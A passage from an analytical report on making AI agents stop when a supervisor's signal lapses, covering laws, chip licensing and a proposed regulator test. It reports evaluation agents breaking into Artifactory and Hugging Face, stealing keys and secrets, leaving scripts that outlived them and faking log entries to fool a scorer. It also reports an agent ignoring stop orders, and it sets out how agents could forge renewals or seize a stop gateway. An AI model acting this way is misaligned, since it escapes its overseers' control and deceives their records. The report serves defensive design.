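| 4–7 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' traffic. OpenAI revokes their credentials, rebuilds Artifactory and resumes the tests. | Lapsed only if the renewals passed through Artifactory. Staff would have renewed the leases at the restart. |
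| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. | Continued. |
| 12 July, about 01:30 UTC | Many agents stop at the same moment. METR does not know why. | Unknown. Nothing connects the event to a supervisor's signal. |
| 19 July | An alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37. | Continued until staff intervened. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. | Made no difference, because staff were already stopping the runs. |

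An automatic heartbeat from OpenAI's servers would almost certainly have continued throughout the attack, because those servers were running the agents. Staff began to stop the runs more than eight and a half days after data first leaked from a Hugging Face worker.

The agents' simultaneous stop on 12 July is the closest example of a lapse. METR thinks an external process probably killed them, because they had not been discussing a shared deadline. The agents that stopped included the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply afterwards. Cutting off an agent's computing power clearly stops it, but here that seems to have happened by luck.

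The account of how OpenAI responded comes only from the company, because METR had agreed to leave detection and response out of its investigation. Even so, the account is unflattering, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI is building a form of stop on silence in which an alert pages staff, and the system terminates the evaluation if they do not respond within a short time. This would help if an alert arrived while everyone was asleep, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when staff responded and let the run continue. Another new OpenAI rule fits that case better. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so the rule would have required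 a pause if the alert had counted as severe.

Both rules depend on something noticing the misbehaviour. In hindsight, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which examines the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Preventing the behaviour may be easier than catching it. In OpenAI's later tests, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products.

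### Stop orders sent from a phone

A supervisor who notices the misbehaviour still needs a stop that works. In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Krebs on Security (2026) describes as director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, could not halt an OpenClaw agent that was deleting her email. She had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved.

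The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the Meta AI director's account and describes her screenshot. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She then ran to the computer hosting it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes on that machine.

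Yue blames the loss of her original instruction on compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limited memory. The size of her inbox triggered compaction, which removed her requirement for approval because it existed only as text in the conversation.

That doesn't explain why three later orders failed. A likely reason appears in the release notes for version 2026.2.24 of the framework, which came out shortly afterwards. OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases its software treats as commands to stop. This suggests that Yue's messages arrived but the software passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. The notes do not mention her case, so the connection is an inference.

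The software still recognizes a stop phrase only when it is the whole message, and the examples in the notes do not include the message she sent at 6:02. A frightened user should not have to guess the right wording. ISO 13850 requires that a single human action trigger an emergency stop, and a button in the app, connected to a program outside the agent, would come much closer to meeting that requirement than a list of phrases.

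This active stop failed after the message had crossed the link. A heartbeat from Yue's phone would not have lapsed by itself, because the phone was still connected. However, a lease would have given her a second way to stop the agent. If her phone had been renewing a one-minute lease and she had switched the phone off at 6:01, a separate gateway would have refused the agent's commands by 6:02. She would have lost more email in that minute, but no software would have had to interpret her words.

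### What keeps running after the lease expires

When a lease expires, only the programs that need it to run will stop. In the July incident, work repeatedly outlasted the agent that had started it. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. If OpenAI had let only the first agent's lease expire, the project would have continued.

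Some agents also left scripts that kept reporting to the board after the agents had finished. Others left a signing key and code for forging access tokens in Artifactory's storage, neither of which needed to stay running. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found both and used them to regain administrator access.

Credentials can also outlast a lease by a long time. On 9 July, agents obtained Artifactory tokens that were valid for a year.

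OpenAI's leases could not have applied to Hugging Face's computers. The agents had installed a script on some of them that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset. If all the agents had stopped, the script would have received no new commands, but it would have kept checking for them, and only Hugging Face could remove it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. METR quotes the reasoning of agents that then found their keys no longer worked. One considered obtaining a new token but decided to wait.

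Scheduled jobs can restart work long after a stop. Willison (2026) notes in another post that Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork skips a scheduled task while the user's computer is asleep and runs it automatically when the computer wakes. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* for version 2026.9.2, eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart. Both features are convenient after ordinary interruptions, but a radio-controlled crane must not restart by itself when its link returns. An agent's scheduler should therefore check for a live lease when a job starts, even if the lease was valid when the agent scheduled the job.

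| What remains | Does expiry stop it? |
|---|---|
| A copy or sub-agent that works through the same gateway | Yes, if it needs a live lease of its own or its parent's |
| A copy on a computer outside the operator's control | No, although tools that check the lease will refuse its calls |
| A scheduled job | Yes, if the scheduler checks the lease when the job starts |
| A job that an outside service has accepted | No; the service has to cancel it |
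| A stolen password or a long-lived token | No; the service that accepts it has to revoke it |
| Keys, code and notes in shared storage | No; somebody has to find and delete them |

The big advantage of expiry over stopping agents by hand is that nobody needs a complete list of them. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all workloads using the family of models behind the attack. On 29 July they shut down another version they had since found running with little traffic. If each workload had needed a person to renew its lease, the forgotten one would have stopped by itself, but a server that renewed every lease automatically would have kept it running.

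### Blocking a message or forging one

An agent can defeat an active stop by keeping one message from taking effect, for example by blocking the supervisor's connection or shutting down the program that listens for her command. Under a passive stop, blocking the connection would halt the agent, so to keep running it has to make sure that valid renewals keep arriving.

The agent could forge or replay the renewals, but an authentication code and a counter make this hard, as they do for an attacker on a radio link. A passive stop is therefore harder to defeat than an active one, as long as the gateway remains secure. An agent can defeat both kinds of stop by taking over the gateway or finding a tool that does not check the lease.

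The agents in the July incident got past authentication in two ways. On 26 June they submitted a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, and Artifactory mistakenly returned a valid one. On 13 July they stole Artifactory's signing key and used it to make their own tokens. These tokens gave access to software and were unrelated to heartbeats, but a faulty check or a stolen key would also defeat an authenticated heartbeat. On 19 July the agents also read 956 secrets from a cloud service where OpenAI stored credentials, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. A renewal key stored there would probably have been among them. The key should be on a separate system that the agent and its tools cannot reach.

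An agent can also preserve renewals sent by a server or a person. If a server renews the lease automatically, the agent only has to leave the server alone, but if a person decides whether to renew it, the agent has to avoid alarming that person.

METR found that agents had worked out how to make the record of their actions show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents' reasoning shows that they aimed to deceive the automated scorer, with no sign of trying to fool people. But the same technique could deceive a supervisor who relies on such a record to decide whether to renew a lease.

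### When does protecting the link pay?

If stopping would make an agent's task fail, avoiding the stop is part of doing the task, even if the agent has nothing like a fear of death. Agents in the July incident already treated interruptions as obstacles to their tasks. Their sandboxes sometimes reset and erased recent work, so they set up automated logs to predict the resets and limit the damage. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent, and its agents rarely gave up.

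The same incident also offers evidence against a general drive to survive, because many agents risked crashing their own runs in experiments that gathered information for the others. In other settings, though, researchers have found that AI models sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down.

A simple condition shows when an agent that maximises expected value would protect the link:

**q × V > c**

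Here q is the chance that the signal goes silent during the task, V is the value to the agent of continuing instead of stopping, and c is the value the agent gives up to protect the link. The risk of being caught and punished adds to c. The condition assumes that protection always works. If it works only some of the time, the left side has to be multiplied by the chance that it works.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 1,000 points to an agent and the link has a 2% chance of going silent. Protecting the task from a lost link is then worth 20 points. If the agent can do this by editing a settings file and loses only 1 point in the process, it gains overall. If authentication raises that loss to 50 points, tampering leaves the agent worse off. But for a task worth 10,000 points, protection is worth 200 points, and the agent gains again. Authentication can make tampering a net loss for most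 tasks without removing the incentive.

The designer can also reduce the other two quantities. Cutting the chance of silence from 2% to 0.2% lowers the value of protection in the last example from 200 points to 20, which is below the cost of 50. Nuisance stops are therefore a bigger problem with an agent than with a conveyor, because they give the agent a reason to tamper with the stop. Regularly saving the agent's work lowers V, because an agent that can resume from where it left off is only delayed.

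Some ways of protecting the link are harmless. If an agent reconnects a dropped Wi-Fi network, its supervisor can still stop it by no longer sending renewals. Forging renewals is harmful because it lets the agent keep running after she stops sending them.

The condition also applies to an active stop if q is the chance that someone sends a stop command and c is the effort needed to block it. Blocking usually takes less effort than forging, so an agent has an incentive to interfere with an active stop in more cases.

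### Can the incentive be removed?

A designer could try to build an agent that gains nothing from tampering, instead of making tampering harder. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem, using the title word to mean an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. One approach it examines, utility indifference, adjusts the agent's goals so that it expects the same value whether or not somebody presses its shutdown button. This makes V zero in the condition above, so the agent would not spend any resources to protect the link.

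They found that making an agent indifferent to shutdown is not enough, because it still has no reason to keep its shutdown button working or to give one to the agents it creates. Stop on silence partly solves the first problem, because an agent that neglects the link until it breaks will stop, rather than becoming impossible to stop as it would with a broken stop button. The second problem remains, so the gateway has to impose leases on sub-agents itself rather than rely on their parent.

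The adjustment can also be too large. If the agent expects more value from being shut down than from working, it has a reason to cause the shutdown. Under stop on silence, it could do this simply by disconnecting itself. Such an agent would be safer than one that resists shutdown, but it would be useless for work.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot is uncertain how good its action would be for the person. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. Waiting has an expected value of 8 if the person knows whether the action is harmful and stops it only when it is. The robot therefore gains by leaving the off switch enabled. This incentive weakens if the person often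 makes mistakes, and disappears if the robot is certain about the value of its action.

The game does not include a lost link. If one were added, and silence came only from flat batteries and interference, the robot would learn nothing from the silence about whether its action is harmful. Continuing would still have an expected value of 4, compared with 0 for stopping. A robot that willingly obeys a person's stop command may therefore have a reason to override a timeout.

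Silence becomes informative if the supervisor also uses it deliberately. Suppose she always withholds the renewal when the action is harmful, and accidents silence the link 5% of the time. After a silence, the chance that the action is harmful is then 83%, and continuing has an expected value of −15, so the robot does better by stopping. If accidents silenced the link half the time, stopping and continuing would be equally good. A reliable link therefore lowers q for an agent that would tamper and gives an uncertain agent a better reason to accept the stop.

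### Does the comparison with machines hold?

Deochake's work on expiring credentials is the best argument that it would. An agent cannot use a tool that rejects its calls, whatever the agent has decided to do, just as a motor cannot run without current. However, the agent in Deochake's test was not trying to break into the tools, and the agents in July were very good at breaking in.

OpenAI gives the best argument against the comparison. After the incident, it advised designers to assume that models may "attempt to attack the control environment itself". Soares and colleagues explain that an agent has, by default, an incentive to resist correction if its goals differ from what its designers intended. A crane has no such incentive. This difference also undermines the calculations behind machine safety, because a rate of one dangerous failure in a million hours assumes that parts fail by chance.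 Hundreds of agents that search for weaknesses and tell each other what they find can routinely exploit a fault that would rarely occur by chance.

Machine designers have some experience with deliberate interference. They authenticate radio signals to guard against attackers, and railways have had to deal with drivers who wedged the dead man's pedal. OpenAI's remedy is to use several independent controls, which could include a lease, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them at once. This is a good answer if the controls are independent. If a lease, a monitoring tool and a network barrier all kept their keys in one cloud account, they would all fail if an agent read that account.

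The comparison with a crane is close enough to be useful for an agent that cannot break into its gateway. With agents like those of July 2026, the operator has to treat the gateway as a target, give it its own keys and hardware, and have someone attack it regularly to test its security.

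## Do AI laws or chip proposals require stopping on silence, and should they?

None of the main AI shutdown provisions in the European Union or the United States requires an AI system to stop when its supervisor's signal disappears. Several require, or would require, a way to stop the system on command, and the others call only for plans or reports. The closest equivalent to stopping on silence is a proposal for AI chips that work only while they hold a current licence.

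### What the shutdown provisions require

The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, uses terms familiar from machine safety. Paragraph 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the Act's rules on human oversight, covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The paragraph requires a stop on command, but it does not require the system to halt if the overseer has gone home or lost the connection.

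The wording does require someone to work out what the safe state is, which a stop on silence would also need. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, but it does not require a device that detects an inattentive overseer. The Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so Article 14 will not apply to them until December 2027 at the earliest.

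The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. A full shutdown meant ending the training and halting every copy and derivative under the developer's control, but not copies on other people's computers. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, although he acknowledged the risks.

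As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control a critical infrastructure facility to be able to disable that control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The operator would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI. Legislators removed the shutdown duty before the governor signed the act, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains.

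The section now in force, the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only "a risk management policy after deploying the system". Read literally, this would let an operator run a power station with AI before writing the policy. Readers could easily mistake this law for a shutdown law because the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

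Two other states have taken different approaches. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Reportable incidents include a model subverting its developer's controls. Tennessee lets courts order models to be shut down or retrained if they break a new law on conversational AI, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group that opposes the law.

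### Two proposals for emergency shutdown powers

The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would direct the Department of Homeland Security to make large AI companies "maintain a technical capability" to stop inference (the running of a trained model), cut off users and shut the whole system down. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take any of these steps. The company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had obeyed, and defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

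The bill's definition of serious incidents includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It does not include losing contact with a supervisor. The definition also excludes structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in committee.

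California published recommendations for a similar power in the same month. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect immediately, but officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger had passed.

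CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. Independent bodies would periodically test the procedures to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. These requirements will not be binding unless the state legislature passes them.

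| Provision | Status in late November 2026 | What causes the stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Adopted, not yet applicable | A command from the overseer |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | A command from the developer |
| Montana, AI in critical infrastructure | In force | No stop required |
| New York RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | No stop required |
| Tennessee SB 1493 | Enacted | A court order |
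| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | A command from the company or the department |
| California recommendations | Not binding | A command from the company or the state |

Under the provisions that require a stop, a fault can stay hidden until somebody needs the stop, as it can with a radio button that transmits only when pressed. California's periodic tests would reduce this problem, but a mechanism that failed the day after a test might stay broken until the next one.

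### Chips that need a licence

Offline licensing would build a form of stop on silence into the hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, presents a design in which an AI chip works only if it has an unused licence from a regulator. The main purpose is to prevent unregulated training of dangerous models and to enforce export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as cryptographic keys that act as temporary passwords. Such a system would work roughly as follows:

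1. **Signing.** The regulator writes a licence for a particular chip and signs it with a secret key. The chip can check the signature but cannot produce one.
2. **Loading.** The chip's operator loads the licence. The chip needs no live connection to the regulator, which is why the method is called offline.
3. **Counting.** The chip deducts its work from the allowance in the licence, for instance a set number of operations or memory transfers.
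4. **Expiry.** When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or continues at reduced capacity.
5. **Renewal.** The operator obtains a new licence. If the regulator refuses or does not answer, the chip stays restricted.

Petrie's design needs three security features. Firmware verification prevents the owner from installing a version of the chip's built-in control software that skips the licence check. Rollback protection prevents the owner from going back to an older, genuine version written before the check existed. Secure memory keeps the record of used licences through a power cut, so switching the chip off and on does not make a used licence valid again.

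### A meter is not a timeout

A licence that counts operations limits how much work a chip does but not how long it takes. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a licence for 10²¹ operations lasts a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, at full load. At half load it lasts about 23 days, and a chip that sits idle for a year can still use its whole allowance afterwards.

An agent on that chip could therefore keep working for days after the regulator decided not to renew its licence. To limit the delay to 60 seconds at full load, the regulator could license only 6 × 10¹⁶ operations at a time for each chip. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would then need about 1,700 new licences a second. A server could issue them automatically, but the chips would need a constant connection, so the licensing would no longer be offline.

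A clock in the chip would give a true timeout, as long as the owner could not stop it or set it back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly proposes that AI chips require periodic authorisation from the compute provider, the company that supplies the computing power.

Even with a reliable clock, a chip licence is poorly suited to stopping a single agent. One chip may serve many customers at once, so an expired licence would halt all of them. Cutting off their computing power would also leave orders and payments half finished. If expiry only reduced the chip's capacity, the agent might keep running, because running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one. A licence also depends on the regulator's decision about the chip's owner, so it can stay valid while nobody is supervising the agent.

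### How far the hardware has come

In 2024 Petrie estimated that existing AI chips could support offline licensing within a year if they had the three security features. Public documentation suggests that Nvidia's H100 has them. But the licensing system that would use them is only a design, and the regulator that would issue the licences has only been proposed.

The American research organisations RAND and the Center for a New American Security have studied similar mechanisms. A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a separate secure processor beside the AI chip. The processor would check the chip's work against rules that the parties could update, and block work that broke them. In principle, one rule could require a fresh signal from a supervisor. Manufacturers could not add the processor with a firmware update, because it would need a tamper-resistant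 enclosure.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes chip controls as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not as perfect security. That may be good enough for export control, where catching most smugglers is useful, but it would be a weak basis for an emergency stop, which has to work whenever it is needed.

### Reasons to require a stop on silence

A rule requiring systems to stop on silence would make developers decide before deployment what the safe state is, how long the timeout lasts and who owns the signal. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only the first of these. SB 1047 used "promptly" and Montana's original bill used "a reasonable amount of time" where each should have given a number. A developer who has to declare a timeout of 60 seconds must find out how long every tool and sub-agent takes to stop.

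Naming an owner of the signal would help with forgotten agents. After the July incident, for example, OpenAI overlooked one version of its model when it shut down the others.

An inspector could also test compliance by cutting the link and timing how long the agent takes to stop. Testing a stop on command relies on company staff who, during an inspection, are awake and expecting to give the command, while a stop on silence has to work without them. Many faults in a stop on silence also show up in normal use, because a dead renewal server or a lost key stops the agent.

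Stopping on silence would also work faster than a government order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department must first determine that an incident has occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. That care is reasonable before shutting down a major AI service, but an agent that makes two tool calls a second can do a lot during the consultation.

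### Halted services

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that many businesses now depend on AI models, so a sudden shutdown could disrupt them overnight. He is discussing a stop on command, but the concern applies even more to a stop on silence, because it can happen without anyone deciding to stop. The robotaxi fleets that froze in traffic show how one failed server can stop many machines at once.

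Better engineering is part of the answer. A renewal server that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. Two such servers would be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year if their failures were independent. The failures would not be independent if both servers ran in the same data centre or received the same faulty update.

The other part is to require a fallback along with the stop. Montana's original bill required operators to show that they could run a facility without the AI. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions moving operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the technology. If a hospital cannot work for an hour without its AI agent, an ordinary power cut already puts it in danger, and the rule would at least reveal that risk. But some services have no good fallback yet, so lawmakers would have to allow them a longer timeout or exempt harmless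 actions.

### Jamming the signal

Anyone who can block the renewals can stop the agent. A criminal might do this to demand a ransom, or to disable an agent defending a network against him. A legal duty to stop on silence would make the attack more attractive, because criminals would know that every regulated agent had this weakness.

Stopping on silence adds little risk for many agents, because an agent that reaches its AI model over the internet already stops when somebody cuts its connection. It adds more risk for an agent that runs on local computers and could otherwise keep working through an outage. A shared renewal server is also a more valuable target than any one customer, because attacking it could stop thousands of agents.

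Operators can send renewals by several routes and lengthen the timeout. With a timeout of 15 minutes, an attacker has to block every route for up to 15 minutes, and staff have time to react. An unsupervised agent could also keep acting for that long, so the longer timeout should apply only to actions that cannot do serious damage.

### Power over the renewals

Klaassen and Frazier warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains unclear who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Expiring permissions make the question of who harder, because whoever issues the renewals can shut a system down by not issuing one.

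An order under the AI Kill Switch Act requires the department to find that an incident has occurred and to report it to Congress. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, although the order stays in force meanwhile. By contrast, an official who let a licence lapse might never have to give a reason. A government could use lapses against a company it disliked, or against a foreign country that had bought licensed chips.

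For software agents, the law can avoid the problem by making the operator responsible for the renewals. The regulator would test the stop but hold no key to it. This does not work for chip licences, because they exist to let somebody other than the owner withhold permission. A fair chip scheme would need to treat a refusal to renew like a shutdown order, with written reasons and a quick appeal. It should probably let the chip keep working until the appeal is decided, unless the danger is immediate.

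### Compliance by automatic heartbeat

A company could satisfy a badly written rule by running a small program that renews every lease indefinitely. Its agents would stop whenever an inspector cut the link, but nobody would have to watch them the rest of the time. The public would believe the rule guaranteed supervision when it only protected against a broken network.

The remedy is to require a named person's confirmation as well as the automatic renewals, and to test what happens when either is lost. Supervisors may still confirm without thinking, just as some train drivers reset their alerters out of habit. Although a law cannot make supervisors pay attention, a regulator could compare their confirmations with the record of what they had opened beforehand.

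A stop on silence would also miss incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI's own servers were working. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in the ITPro article that AI runs in so many places that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". If leases expire, nobody has to find every copy, but this works only where the tools check for a live lease.

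These limits are reasons against requiring every AI system to stop on silence, and against relying on that stop alone. There is still a good case for requiring it, in addition to a stop on command, for agents that run unattended and can control essential equipment, move large sums of money or change systems that other people depend on. For a chatbot that drafts emails, the nuisance would outweigh the benefit. Chip licences are too blunt for this purpose, and nobody has yet shown how to limit the issuer's power.

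### A test that a regulator could run

Suppose a water company uses an agent to adjust its pumps and order treatment chemicals. The company has declared a 60-second timeout for the link and requires its supervisor to confirm every hour that she is still on duty. Before the test, the regulator attaches recorders to the pump controller and the ordering system, where the agent cannot alter them. The inspector waits until the agent has a sub-agent running, a chemical order in progress and a scheduled job due in ten minutes.

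| Part of the test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Link to cut | The lease renewals on their way to the gateway. The agent keeps its connections to its AI model and its tools. |
| Maximum time to the last external action | 62 seconds after the last valid renewal: the declared timeout plus 2 seconds for clock error. |
| Required end state | The ordinary controller runs the pumps at settings that staff have approved. The sub-agent has stopped. A list shows each unfinished order as completed, cancelled or unknown. |
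| Conditions for restart | The return of the link starts nothing. A named person reviews the list, finds the cause of the stop and grants a new lease. |

The inspector must leave the agent's other connections working. If she disconnected its whole network, even an agent with no timer would pass, because it could not reach the pumps. The recorders must log when each action takes effect, not when the agent requested it, so that a chemical order held in a queue is counted. If an outside supplier accepted an order before the limit and cannot cancel it, the company may pass only if that order is on the list.

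After the stop, the inspector restores the link and waits 15 minutes. The scheduled job must not run. She then replays an old renewal and sends a command with the expired lease, and the gateway must reject both.

In the second run, the link stays connected but the supervisor stops confirming. The agent must stop within 61 minutes and 2 seconds of her last confirmation. That limit allows one hour for the confirmation to expire, one minute for a lease renewed just before then, and two seconds for clock differences. A company that relied on an automatic heartbeat would fail this test. The water supply must continue throughout both runs, so the company should rehearse them on a copy of the system with simulated pumps.

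One successful run is weak evidence that the stop works reliably. Even after 30 successes in 30 runs, the inspector can be 95% confident only that the stop fails less than about 10% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, which is practical on a copy if a program cuts the link. These figures assume that failures happen by chance. That may not hold for an agent that might attack its gateway, so the regulator also needs a team that tries to keep the agent running after the renewals stop.
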